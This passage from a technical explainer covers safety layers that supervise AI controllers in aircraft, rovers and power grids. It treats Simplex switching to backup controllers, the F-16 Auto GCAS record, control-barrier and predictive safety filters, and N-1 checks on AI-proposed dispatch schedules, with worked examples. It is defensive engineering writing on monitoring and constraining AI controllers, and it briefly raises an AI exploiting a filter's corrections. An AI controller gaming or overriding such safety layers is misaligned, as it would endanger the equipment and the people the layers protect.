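When several controllers work together, one backup may depend on another. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover with one controller for choosing destinations and another for steering. When the battery runs low, the destination controller switches to a backup that sends the rover back to the last charging station. The battery is sure to last only if the steering controller keeps to an energy budget, which only its backup guarantees, so both controllers have to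 switch together. A grid with separate AI controllers for dispatch and frequency would also have to switch both together if the frequency backup relied on reserves that only the dispatch backup was certain to keep.

For a complicated plant, it may be impossible to prove in advance which states the backup can handle. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces that proof with a check at run time. At every step, the backup makes a plan that starts with the AI's proposed command and continues with commands that should bring the plant to safety. The monitor simulates the plan. If every state stays within limits, and the last command can be repeated forever without breaking a limit, the monitor stores the plan and executes its first command. Otherwise, it executes the next command of the last plan that passed.

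Suppose the true level in the tank could be as high as 9.0 metres, and the AI proposes another minute of filling. The plan is to fill for one minute, then close the valve and keep it closed. The simulated level peaks at 9.8 metres, so the plan passes and the tank fills for another minute. The level is now 9.2 metres, and the AI proposes one more minute. This time the simulated peak is 10.0 metres, so the plan fails. The monitor instead follows the stored plan, whose next command is to close the valve, and the level stops at 9.8 metres.

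The backup can now be a neural network, or even be wrong, without endangering the plant. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller proposes, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. If a check runs out of time, the system can still use the stored plan. Because a monitor could meet this standard by rejecting everything, a second theorem gives the conditions under which the AI always keeps control. The AI's commands must always leave a way to reach safety, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan.

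In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew without the checks. With the checks, all 15 crossed while keeping 1,500 feet apart. They flew in a pattern that resembled a roundabout, although nobody had programmed that pattern.

In infrastructure, the weak point of a stored plan is its last command, which must be safe to hold forever. Keeping the valve closed prevents an overflow, but the town eventually runs out of water. A power grid cannot stop, so it has no such command. A stored plan can keep it safe only until its reserves run out, and people or another controller must have taken over by then. The simulation also checks the plan only against the disturbances it allows for, so even a plan that has just passed may fail if a large generator trips outside that range.

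### The F-16 record

The best-documented switching layer in service is Auto GCAS, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that saved the F-16 student pilot in 2016. The US Air Force began using it in late 2014. The controller it supervises is the pilot. A computer continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

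Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's own account, lists 12 saves involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an older count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch still cited "at least" 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report on plans to fit the system to Israeli F-16s.

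These saves are unusually good evidence because it is fairly clear what would have happened without the system. In two cases over Nevada in 2020, the system took over from unconscious pilots at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the system had begun the pull-up while they were still unconscious.

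The system's failure rate is harder to determine. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that it can prevent 98% of deaths from flying an intact F-16 into the ground. That figure describes what the system should be able to do. Calculating a rate from actual service would also require the number of protected aircraft that hit the ground anyway. One known failure began outside the collision software. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, and within half a minute its navigation unit and Auto GCAS had both stopped working. The aircraft crashed. The designers had chosen to have the system turn off when equipment it relies on fails, rather than risk a recovery based on false navigation data. As a result, pilots can lose the protection just when they are in the most trouble.

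The designers worried more about unwanted activations than missed ones. Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that an activation is acceptable only if the same manoeuvre, started 1.5 seconds later, would not clear the ground. An alert pilot would have pulled up before such an activation. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Before the system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and engineers adjusted the predictions and altitude buffers to reduce false alarms.

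The effort seems to have worked. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), which covers the first year of a study of pilots who fly with the system, found that they generally trusted it to an appropriate degree and attributed its faults to hardware. But trust is only indirect evidence of a low false-alarm rate. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that a version for light aircraft prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. However, when run on tracking data from more than 8,000 real flights, the software would have stepped in needlessly on over 30% of them, especially near airports, where, for example, it treated practice landings as crashes.

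The F-16 tests also raised the question of whether the supervised controller should be allowed to interrupt the backup. Pilots insisted on final authority, and an early version let them override the recovery at any time. A test engineer quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, recalls that a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The system in service still has an override, because a pilot may know about something missing from the terrain map. The case for giving an AI controller an override is much weaker, and the Simplex rule does not allow one.

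The US Navy is about to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Infrastructure operators should be more careful about copying it. Rolling upright and pulling up is the right response to nearly every dive, but a grid needs different responses to an overloaded line and to high voltage, and the wrong one can make things worse. Pilots also rarely want to be near the ground. An AI controller trained to cut costs will often run close to a limit because running there saves money, so its backup would have to take over far more often than the F-16's does.

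### Tests with learned controllers

The evidence for layers that supervise neural networks comes from laboratories and simulations. In 2025, Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a physical rover and a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. For the pendulum, they calculated in advance a region of states from which the simple controller was certain to regain balance, and the monitor switched to that controller when the pendulum was about to leave the region. Nobody could write such equations for everything a rover might meet, so the rover's monitor enforced limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles. In both cases, the switch prevented failures that the neural network would have caused. The monitor can also switch when the network's output arrives late. The researchers acknowledge that nobody needs a neural network to balance a pendulum. The pendulum test therefore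 shows that the switch works on a fast system, but it provides little evidence about whether the AI is worth having.

Bansal and colleagues address the drawbacks of a cautious backup. In an earlier design for self-driving vehicles, the safety layer could respond to an obstacle the AI had missed only by stopping the vehicle, and its caution slowed the vehicle even when the AI was working properly. In Synergistic Simplex, the layer first sends the AI the limit its proposal would break and requests a new one. The vehicle follows the second proposal if it passes the same check; otherwise, the backup takes over. The researchers prove that the executed command is always safe, as long as the check never passes an unsafe command and the backup always has a safe one available. The safety layer may also use some of the AI's output, such as the position of lane markings, although safety standards forbid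 this and it weakens the layer's independence unless strict conditions hold.

A second attempt would be easy to add to a grid controller. Dispatch allows minutes for it, and even Shamseldein's frequency controller has time for several more tries in each cycle. A second attempt might not have helped much when the grid's inertia changed and the checker rejected 99.9% of proposals, because an AI that is wrong about the physics of the whole grid may well get the second answer wrong too. Retries also add to the delay in the tank formula. Giving the AI another minute to find a better command before the valve began to close would lower the switching point from 9.1 metres to 8.9.

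## Correcting a command before it is executed

A Simplex layer can only pass a command or hand the equipment over to the backup controller. If an AI controller commands a storage unit to deliver 1 megawatt when no more than 0.5 is safe, the backup takes over and may deliver nothing. A safety filter instead reduces the command to 0.5 megawatts and leaves the AI in control. Its corrections can also start small and grow as the system nears a limit, which avoids the abruptness of switching controllers. But the filter has to calculate how much is safe, while a Simplex layer only has to determine whether to switch.

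Barrier filters calculate the correction by restricting how fast the system may approach its limits. Predictive filters plan several steps ahead and check that a safe way to continue exists.

### The barrier condition

Let $h(x)$ measure the margin that remains in state $x$, so that the safe set is every state with $h(x) \geq 0$. The system can leave this set only by passing through $h = 0$. It therefore stays inside if the margin never shrinks at that boundary:

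$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq 0 \quad \text{whenever } h = 0.$$

As Hobbs and colleagues explain, this condition is impractical for a filter, because it does nothing until the margin has gone and then requires the approach to stop at once. The solution is a weaker condition that applies everywhere in the safe set:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h.$$

The positive number $\gamma$ is the gain. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. In the worst case, the two sides of the inequality are equal and the margin decays as $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which never reaches zero.

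The command affects $dh/dt$ through the plant's dynamics. Many plants fit the form $dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ is what the plant does by itself and $g(x)u$ is the effect of the command. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \nabla h \cdot f(x) + \nabla h \cdot g(x)\,u.$$

Once the filter has measured the state, everything here except $u$ is a known number, so the condition is a linear inequality in the command. If some available command satisfies it in every safe state, $h$ is a control barrier function. The filter looks for the nearest such command:

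$$u_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot f + \nabla h \cdot g\,u \geq -\gamma h, \quad u_{\min} \leq u \leq u_{\max}.$$

This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. If only one limit matters and no device is at the end of its range, there is even a formula. Write the inequality as $b \cdot u \geq c$. When the proposed command falls short by $d = c - b \cdot u_{\text{prop}} > 0$, the executed command is

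$$u_{\text{exec}} = u_{\text{prop}} + \frac{d}{\lVert b \rVert^2}\,b.$$

Each device takes a share of the correction in proportion to its influence on the margin.

Ames, Xu and colleagues formalised the method in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) lists uses in cars, quadrotors and walking robots.

Finding $h$ is the hard part. For the car at distance $d$ from a wall, $h$ is $d - v^2/2a$, the distance left after braking. Most plants have no such simple formula, and *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) identifies finding a workable $h$ and actuator limits as the main obstacles to using these filters. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that avoids this search by simulating a backup controller at every update and applying the barrier condition to the simulated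 path. This takes more computing, and someone has to design the backup controller.

### A worked example with stored energy

A supercapacitor stores much less energy than a battery but can release it faster. Let $s$ be its charge, from 0 to 1, with a floor of 0.10. When it delivers $P$ megawatts, the charge falls at

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -0.4193P$$

per second, so a full unit delivering 1 megawatt would be empty in 2.4 seconds. The margin is $h = s - 0.10$. With a gain of 2, the barrier condition becomes

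$$-0.4193P \geq -2(s - 0.10), \quad \text{or} \quad P \leq 4.77(s - 0.10).$$

| Charge | Permitted discharge |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.91 MW (no effect on a 1 MW unit) |
| 0.31 | 1.00 MW |
| 0.20 | 0.48 MW |
| 0.12 | 0.10 MW |
| 0.10 | 0 |

If the AI proposes 0.8 megawatts at a charge of 0.20, the filter executes 0.48. A proposal of 0.3 would pass unchanged.

The gain determines how early the filter starts limiting power. With a gain of 2, a 1-megawatt unit can run at full power until its charge falls to 0.31. With a gain of 10, it can do so until 0.14, but the filter then has to cut its output much more sharply. A high gain makes more of the stored energy available, but it can let the charge fall below the floor when the filter updates only at intervals. Suppose the filter updates every 0.1 seconds and holds the command in between. With a gain of 15 and a charge of 0.12, it permits 0.72 megawatts,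 and by the next update the charge is 0.09, below the floor. After an interval of length $T$ at the maximum permitted power, a margin of $h$ becomes $(1 - \gamma T)h$. To keep the margin from going negative, the gain can be at most $1/T$, which is 10 here.

So far the power has followed the command instantly. Suppose instead that the unit's output takes time to approach the commanded value, with a time constant of 0.2 seconds (the time in which it covers about 63% of the gap). The command then has no immediate effect on $ds/dt$, and the inequality cannot restrict it. Engineers deal with this by applying the barrier step twice. They treat $dh/dt + 2h$, which has to stay above zero, as a new margin with a gain of its own. If the second gain is 1, the commanded power must satisfy

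$$P_{\text{ref}} \leq 0.4P + 0.95(s - 0.10).$$

Allowing for the delay makes the filter considerably more cautious. At a charge of 0.20, it now limits a unit that is already delivering 0.48 megawatts to a command of 0.29, and an idle unit to 0.10. Even at half charge, it limits an idle 1-megawatt unit to 0.38.

A command affects voltage on a large grid less directly, because it acts through several stages of control equipment. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) needed four or five barrier steps for voltage and three for frequency in *Power System CBFs*.

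A filter can also have blind spots, states in which the command momentarily has no effect on the margin. The inequality then holds for every command, so the filter passes whatever the controller proposes. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) simulated this using a model of a real quadrotor, and the system left its safe set even though the filter updated a thousand times a second. Their remedies include pulling the command towards a known safe backup when the system is near a blind spot, and reshaping the safe set so that the blind spots lie where the controller is harmless.

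A safety filter can keep a plant safe and still prevent it from working well. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a filter can destroy the stability of the controller it corrects and create new resting points. The plant could settle at the edge of its safe set, with the AI pushing it outward and the filter holding it back, and never reach the state the operator wanted. The design in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* avoids part of this problem by leaving the existing controller's commands unchanged in a region around the normal operating point.

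### Planning a safe continuation

A predictive filter accepts a command only if it can compute a safe continuation. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed the following cycle:

1. The filter measures the state and receives the AI's proposed command.
2. It searches for a sequence of commands that keeps every predicted state within limits and ends in a terminal set, a region where a simple controller can keep the plant safe from then on. Among all such sequences, it picks the one whose opening command is closest to the proposal.
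3. It executes that opening command and repeats the search at the next update.
4. If a search fails, it plans again over a shorter period. The remainder of the last successful plan is always one possible answer, so with a perfect model the plant still reaches the terminal set.

Black-Box Simplex also stores a safe plan, but it either accepts the AI's command or rejects it. The predictive filter can adjust the command until a safe plan exists.

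Real models are imperfect, so the filter tightens the limits in its plan, by more for each step further ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated pendulum that a learning algorithm had to swing upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. The filter planned 20 steps ahead, and with their settings the limits shrank by more than a third by the last step. The algorithm succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total, without breaking a limit. It did break limits when run without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the data improved its model. It guarantees that the plant stays safe with a chosen probability, provided that the model's errors stay within the assumed bounds.

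A predictive filter can be less cautious than a barrier filter. In the simple version of the supercapacitor example, power follows the command instantly and the filter updates every 0.1 seconds. At a charge of 0.20, a barrier filter with a gain of 2 permits 0.48 megawatts. A predictive filter with an accurate model permits the full 1 megawatt, because the charge will be 0.158 at the next update and the unit can still stop. It would not intervene until the charge fell to 0.14, the same level at which a barrier filter with a gain of 10 begins to intervene. Intervening later makes the correction sharper and leaves less room for a faulty reading.

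| | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at each update | One small quadratic program, plus the work of calculating its coefficients | A whole sequence of commands and states, often with nonlinear equations |
| Model needed | Rates of change in the present state, and a margin function found in advance | Accurate predictions over the whole plan, and a terminal set |
| Source of caution | The gain, which restricts commands early | Tightened limits and the size of the terminal set |

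A small quadratic program can be solved quickly, but computing its coefficients may take longer. In simulations of the hardest case on a standard ten-generator test grid, Albustami and colleagues found that solving the program took 0.27 milliseconds on average and computing the coefficients took 14.9. Each update had to finish within 20 milliseconds. The average update did, but the slowest took 87. Preparing the equations beforehand took minutes for this grid and did not finish in a practical time for a network with 140 buses (connection points).

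Power dispatch is slow enough to allow for a predictive filter's longer calculation, but the filter also needs a terminal set, and a grid has no obvious one because it cannot stop. Voltage on a small network can change within milliseconds, which favours a barrier filter because its calculation is shorter.

### A test on a DC microgrid

In *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch*, Zhou and Zhu (2026) put a barrier filter between a power scheduler and the equipment of a simulated microgrid, a small local network with its own generation and storage. Everything connects to a 3-kilovolt direct-current bus, a shared conductor whose voltage rises when more power flows in than out and falls when more flows out than in. Solar and wind plants supply up to 1 megawatt each. The filter can adjust the commands to a 0.5-megawatt battery, a 1-megawatt supercapacitor and a 0.5-megawatt generator, and it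 can disconnect load in an emergency. The worked example uses this supercapacitor, with the same floor and gains.

A barrier filter needs a model of each device, but manufacturers may not disclose the internal details. Zhou and Zhu therefore build the models from the devices' external responses. Each command passes through a smoothing function slow enough for the device to follow. If the device tracks the smoothed command closely, the smoothing function can serve as its model, and the difference between the device's response and the smoothed command is the model's error. The time constants are 0.2 seconds for the supercapacitor, 1 second for the battery and 5 seconds for the generator. The method makes each device respond more slowly than it could, but more predictably.

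The limits on bus voltage and on the supercapacitor's charge are hard constraints in the quadratic program. Returning the voltage to 3 kilovolts and the charge to 50% are soft goals, which the filter may miss with a penalty. Weights determine which safe command counts as "nearest", and therefore how a correction is divided among the supercapacitor, battery, generator and load shedding. If the soft goals are ignored and no device is at a limit, the published weights give the supercapacitor about 82% of a small voltage correction and the battery 16%. The generator gets 2% because it is slow, and load shedding gets almost nothing because its weight is hundreds of times higher.

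Zhou and Zhu ran four tests of 15 seconds each, all with random fluctuations of up to 100 kilowatts in renewable power:

- In a severe shortage of generation, the filter drew on the battery, the generator and load shedding. The main bus stayed within 2% of its normal voltage.
- When a shortage turned rapidly into a surplus, the battery switched to charging and the deviation reached about 1.8%.
- Renewable power then swung up and down by more than half of its rated value within two seconds. The deviation was about 2%.
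- With the supercapacitor nearly empty, the scheduler's command would have gone on discharging it past its floor. The filter moved the work to other devices, and both the charge and the voltage stayed within limits.

The bus broke its voltage limit within 0.2 seconds in every test without the filter. With the filter, the quadratic program had a solution throughout. Voltages on the separate solar and wind buses varied more, by up to 5% in the first test and 8% in the second. The study lists limits of both 5% and 10% for the main bus, and an 8% deviation would exceed the 5% limit.

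These are good results for a layer that uses no information about the scheduler's internal workings. However, the scenarios fixed the scheduler's commands in advance, and the study describes no trained AI controller. A 15-second test cannot show whether an AI controller would exploit the filter's corrections or keep issuing commands that the filter must correct for hours.

### What the guarantee assumes

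Zhou and Zhu conclude that the barrier constraints guarantee a safe bus voltage, given bounds on model error and on what the devices can do. Readers can use the published parameters to check how much this guarantee covers.

The bus has a capacitance of 60 millifarads, so at 3 kilovolts it stores $\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2 = 270$ kilojoules. A 5% drop in voltage releases about 26 kilojoules. A sudden imbalance of 1 megawatt would drain that much energy in 0.026 seconds, but the filter updates only every 0.1 seconds. If the imbalance began just after an update, the voltage would have fallen about 21% by the next one.

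Faster updates would not be enough. The fastest devices under the filter's control are the supercapacitor and load shedding, both with time constants of 0.2 seconds. Even if both were idle and received their largest commands at the moment of the loss, the bus would lose about 38 kilojoules before they caught up.

The simulated voltage stayed within 2%, so the tests probably contained no such jump. A 2% drop releases 11 kilojoules, which allows an average uncorrected imbalance of 0.11 megawatts over one interval. The random fluctuations, at up to 0.1 megawatts, were smaller than that. The large swings in the third test were spread over up to two seconds, which gave the filter many updates to respond. An average imbalance of 0.13 megawatts can push the bus past its 5% limit within 0.2 seconds. The microgrid's connection to the public grid may also have helped, since it appears in the design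 but not in the filter's equations.

Updating the filter every 0.1 seconds works much better for catching bad commands than for handling sudden losses of power. The filter checks each command before it takes effect, and the smoothing slows down the commands that pass. Even an unchecked 1-megawatt command to the supercapacitor would shift only 21 kilojoules in the first 0.1 seconds. If a broken cable cuts off a 1-megawatt wind plant, the microgrid loses 100 kilojoules in the same time. It would need nearly four times the capacitance to survive one interval of that loss, so it needs a faster response to such faults than this filter provides, for example automatic voltage control inside the converters.

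The guarantee also assumes that power losses on the bus and their rate of change stay within fixed bounds, which Zhou and Zhu set at 0.05 each, apparently in megawatts and megawatts per second. The voltage constraint has no separate allowance for errors in the device models, so these errors must fit within the same bounds. A 1-megawatt device that falls 5% short of its predicted output would use up the whole power allowance. The filter also relies on the rate at which solar and wind power are changing at the moment of the update. The solar and wind models settle with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so this rate is out of date for most of the interval.

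The problem with intervals affects barrier filters in general. The proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, which Brunke and colleagues note would require solving the optimisation infinitely fast. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* that the gap between continuous theory and step-by-step implementation can lead to safety violations on real hardware.

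One remedy is to add a margin for what may happen between updates. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, calculate it from the largest possible second derivative $M$ of the quantity the filter protects. For an interval $\Delta t$, they require its rate of change to be higher by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}M\Delta t.$$

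In simulations of a wheeled robot, adding a margin kept the robot safe where ordinary high-order barriers failed. The margin makes the filter more conservative, and using several margins at once can leave no acceptable command.

Albustami and colleagues instead calculate how far the system could overshoot without an added margin. If the left side of the final barrier inequality can change no faster than $L$ while the filter holds a command, then

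$$h \geq -\frac{L\,\Delta t}{\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_r},$$

where the $\gamma$s are the gains of the $r$ barrier steps. Halving the interval halves the worst overshoot. An operator can use the bound in reverse, by deciding how much overshoot the equipment can tolerate and working out how often the filter has to update. For the microgrid, $L$ would have to cover the sudden loss of a wind plant, and Zhou and Zhu give no such figure.

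### When no command is good enough

Sometimes the optimisation is infeasible. Suppose the microgrid's bus needs another 0.4 megawatts at once, but the supercapacitor's charge limit allows only 0.1 and the battery can add only 0.2. Commands to these two devices could meet the bus's need or respect the charge limit, but not both. The filter can still find a solution if it is allowed to disconnect 0.1 megawatts of load, so its list of commands should include emergency load shedding.

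Albustami and colleagues give an exact test for a single limit. The filter sets every device to whichever end of its range helps most and checks whether the inequality $b \cdot u \geq c$ holds. If the inequality fails even then, no command can satisfy it. The test takes almost no time, so a layer could run it at every update and alert the operator early. It doesn't detect conflicts between limits, such as the conflict in the microgrid example.

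A filter that treats every limit as hard returns nothing when the problem is infeasible. The usual alternative is to add a slack variable $\xi \geq 0$, which turns the condition into

$$b \cdot u \geq c - \xi,$$

and to penalise slack heavily in the optimisation. The filter then always returns a command, and the damage is bounded. With a single barrier step and a gain of $\gamma$, slack that never exceeds $\xi$ lets the margin fall to $-\xi/\gamma$ at worst. In the simple supercapacitor example, slack of 0.02 with a gain of 2 could lower the charge from its floor of 0.10 to 0.09.

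How much this helps depends on how much control the filter has over the plant. In the ten-generator simulation, Albustami and colleagues raised every load by 15% within a second. The filter reduced the worst violation, as measured by the barrier function, by a factor of 5.6. This raised the lowest voltage from about 84% of nominal to about 92%, still below the 95% limit. When loads rose by 20% over two seconds, the unfiltered grid collapsed after 2.6 seconds. The filtered grid did not collapse during the 3.8-second simulation, and its lowest voltage was about 91%.

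The filter improved frequency control much less. When a smaller test grid with four machines lost a generator, the filter reduced the largest deviation from roughly 0.66 hertz to 0.62 (assuming a 60-hertz grid), still above the limit of 0.5. The mathematical certificates that Albustami and colleagues obtained cover only mild disturbances, with a 2% rise in load and small forecast errors.

A soft filter can hide how serious the situation is because it keeps issuing commands that look normal. The layer should report any slack above zero, because the guarantee no longer holds even though the system may stay within its limits. In one of the four-machine tests, for example, the filter used slack during a rise in load and kept every voltage and frequency within limits.

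A predictive filter can fall back on the rest of its previous plan only as long as the plant behaves as the model predicted. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that small deviations can make the filter fail, and add a second optimization problem with softened limits, which always has a solution. Its commands steer the plant back towards states from which the original problem can be solved, though the plant may exceed its limits on the way.

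The filter has to find a solution within each control cycle. When the slowest update takes 87 milliseconds and the cycle is 20 milliseconds, the filter has to hold an old command for several cycles, and the overshoot bound grows in proportion. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for updates in which the filter finds no solution. But the system may already have left the backup's safe set by the time the filter fails, so the layer also has to check that the system is still in that set and switch to the backup while the filter is still finding solutions.

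## Checking and correcting an electricity dispatch schedule

Operators work out a new dispatch schedule every 5 to 15 minutes (Yang, Britto and colleagues, 2026, *GridSFM*, a Microsoft Research white paper). In that time, a computer can simulate the whole grid, then repeat the simulation with each line removed in turn. The number of limits makes the task difficult. The Korean transmission grid has nearly 17,000 (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026, *UNION*), and a change at one plant can affect flows hundreds of kilometres away.

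### The dispatch problem and its two models

The full dispatch problem extends the basic one with reactive power and a separate balance at every bus. For each plant $i$, the operator chooses an output $P_i$ and an amount of reactive power $Q_i$. The voltage at each bus $k$ has a magnitude $V_k$ and an angle $\theta_k$. The angle measures how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of the voltage at another, and power flows from the bus that is ahead to the one that lags. With $D_k$ and $D_k^Q$ as the demand for ordinary and reactive power, the problem is

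$$\min \sum_i C_i(P_i)$$

subject to a balance at every bus,

$$\sum_{i \text{ at } k} P_i - D_k = \sum_j P_{kj}, \qquad \sum_{i \text{ at } k} Q_i - D_k^Q = \sum_j Q_{kj},$$

and to the limits on plants, lines and voltages set out earlier. $P_{kj}$ and $Q_{kj}$ are the flows from bus $k$ towards bus $j$.

The two models differ in how they calculate those flows. In the full (AC) model, a line with reactance $x$ and negligible resistance carries

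$$P_{kj} = \frac{V_k V_j}{x}\sin(\theta_k - \theta_j), \qquad Q_{kj} = \frac{V_k^2 - V_k V_j\cos(\theta_k - \theta_j)}{x},$$

where each voltage is a fraction of its normal value. The line's rating applies to both flows together, so $\sqrt{P_{kj}^2 + Q_{kj}^2}$ has to stay below it.

The simplified (DC) model still describes alternating current, despite its name, but its equations look like those of a direct-current circuit. It fixes every voltage at its normal value, ignores reactive power and losses, and replaces the sine of a small angle with the angle itself:

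$$P_{kj} = \frac{\theta_k - \theta_j}{x}.$$

Because these equations are linear, a computer can quickly find a schedule and prove that it is the cheapest within the model. The AC problem is non-convex, so a solver can stop at a schedule that is cheaper than all its neighbours but not the cheapest overall. *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026) reports this even on a tiny 14-bus grid, where a standard solver's schedules cost 13% more on average than the best of five attempts from different starting points.

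The DC model is good enough for estimating costs. Yang and colleagues found that its costs differed from the AC solver's by an average of 2.8% across 54 grids. However, it has a serious limitation for safety because it doesn't include voltages, so it would not have revealed the danger in Spain. The AC model includes voltages, but only in a steady state, so faster filters have to handle what happens in the seconds between two schedules.

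### A worked check

Suppose a town needs 250 MW, up from 180 in the previous interval. A distant plant, G1, can deliver up to 220 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, over two parallel circuits rated at 150 MW each. A second plant, G2, stands beside the town and costs $50 per megawatt-hour. In the previous interval G1 produced 150 MW and G2 produced 30. The AI proposes to cover the whole increase with G1, which gives 220 and 30 MW. The layer then works through these steps:

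1. It checks that each plant can reach its proposed output in time and that the outputs add up to demand. The proposal passes.
2. It calculates the flows with everything in service. The circuits are identical, so each carries 110 MW, and the proposal passes again.
3. It removes each circuit in turn and recalculates. With one gone, the other has to carry all 220 MW, 70 more than its rating. The proposal breaks the N-1 rule.
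4. It looks for the nearest schedule that passes every check.

(Assume that reserves elsewhere cover the loss of a plant.)

The third step is fast in the DC model because it doesn't require a new simulation for each loss. If line $c$ fails, the flow on line $\ell$ becomes

$$F_\ell^{(c)} = F_\ell + d_{\ell c}F_c,$$

where $d_{\ell c}$ is the share of the lost line's flow that moves onto $\ell$. The shares depend only on the network, so a computer can work them out in advance. Here the share is 1, and the result is 110 + 110 = 220 MW.

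For the fourth step, the layer solves

$$\min\,(P_1 - 220)^2 + (P_2 - 30)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_1 + P_2 = 250, \quad P_1 \leq 150.$$

| | Proposed | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 220 MW | 150 MW |
| G2 | 30 MW | 100 MW |
| Flow on each circuit | 110 MW | 75 MW |
| Flow on one circuit if the other fails | 220 MW | 150 MW |
| Cost per hour | $5,900 | $8,000 |

The N-1 rule adds $2,100 an hour here because it moves 70 MW of generation from a plant that costs $20 per MWh to one that costs $50. An AI that has only seen both circuits working is likely to propose again that the cheaper plant supply 220 MW and the other 30 MW.

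With only two plants, the nearest compliant schedule is also the cheapest, but the two can differ when the layer has a choice of plants to supply the missing power. Suppose a third plant, G3, sits idle beside the town and can generate at $40 per megawatt-hour. The nearest compliant schedule splits the missing 70 MW equally between G2 and G3 and costs $7,650 an hour. The cheapest runs G3 at 100 MW, leaves G2 off and costs $7,000 an hour. A layer can minimise cost instead of distance, but it is then doing the dispatch itself.

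The corrected schedule can also fail the AC check. Suppose the town draws 50 megavars of reactive power over the circuits. After a failure, the surviving circuit would carry $\sqrt{150^2 + 50^2} = 158$ megavolt-amperes, above its rating of 150. G1 then has to drop to about 141 MW and G2 has to rise to about 109 MW, which raises the hourly cost to about $8,270.

On a real grid, an AC check needs a separate power-flow calculation for every possible loss. Park and colleagues' software takes 58 milliseconds to predict a schedule for the Korean grid and solve its power flow. If every calculation took that long, checking 5,000 possible losses one after another would take almost five minutes. A layer could run the calculations in parallel, or use the DC model to find the worst few hundred losses and check only those with the AC model. The DC model would miss a loss that causes dangerous voltages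 but harmless line flows, so the list should also include losses that operators know to be bad for voltage.

### When no schedule complies

Now suppose that G2 can climb only 50 MW in the interval. It reaches 80 MW, G1 may not exceed 150, and the town is 20 MW short. The case is infeasible, and no better AI or better search would help, because the missing power does not exist on the right side of the circuits. Something outside the two-plant schedule has to supply it:

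- **A battery** can deliver the 20 MW. For a 15-minute interval it needs 5 megawatt-hours of charge, and it has to stand on the town's side, since a battery next to G1 would load the same circuits.
- **An emergency rating** lets a line carry more than its normal limit for a short time, before it overheats. If the circuits can each carry 170 MW briefly, G1 can run at 170. After a failure, G2 needs another six minutes to climb the remaining 20 MW, so the rating has to last at least that long.
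- **Load shedding** disconnects 20 MW of demand.

G1 can run at 170 MW without shedding load in advance if an automatic scheme is ready to disconnect 20 MW of customers when a circuit fails. If an interruption costs customers $10,000 per megawatt-hour, cutting 20 MW in advance for 15 minutes costs them $50,000. If each of the two circuits fails once a year on average, the chance of a failure in those 15 minutes is about 1 in 17,500, so the expected cost under the automatic scheme is about $3. The layer has to confirm that the scheme is switched on and fast enough, because without it a failure would overload the other circuit and the town could lose both.

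The calculation represents load shedding with a slack variable, $s$, which is the amount of demand to disconnect. The balance becomes $P_1 + P_2 + s = 250$, and the cost includes $10,000 for each megawatt-hour disconnected. The solver's solution here costs $207,000 an hour, which is clearly too high for a normal schedule. Operators can sometimes avoid shedding load by switching lines, but that requires a different kind of check.

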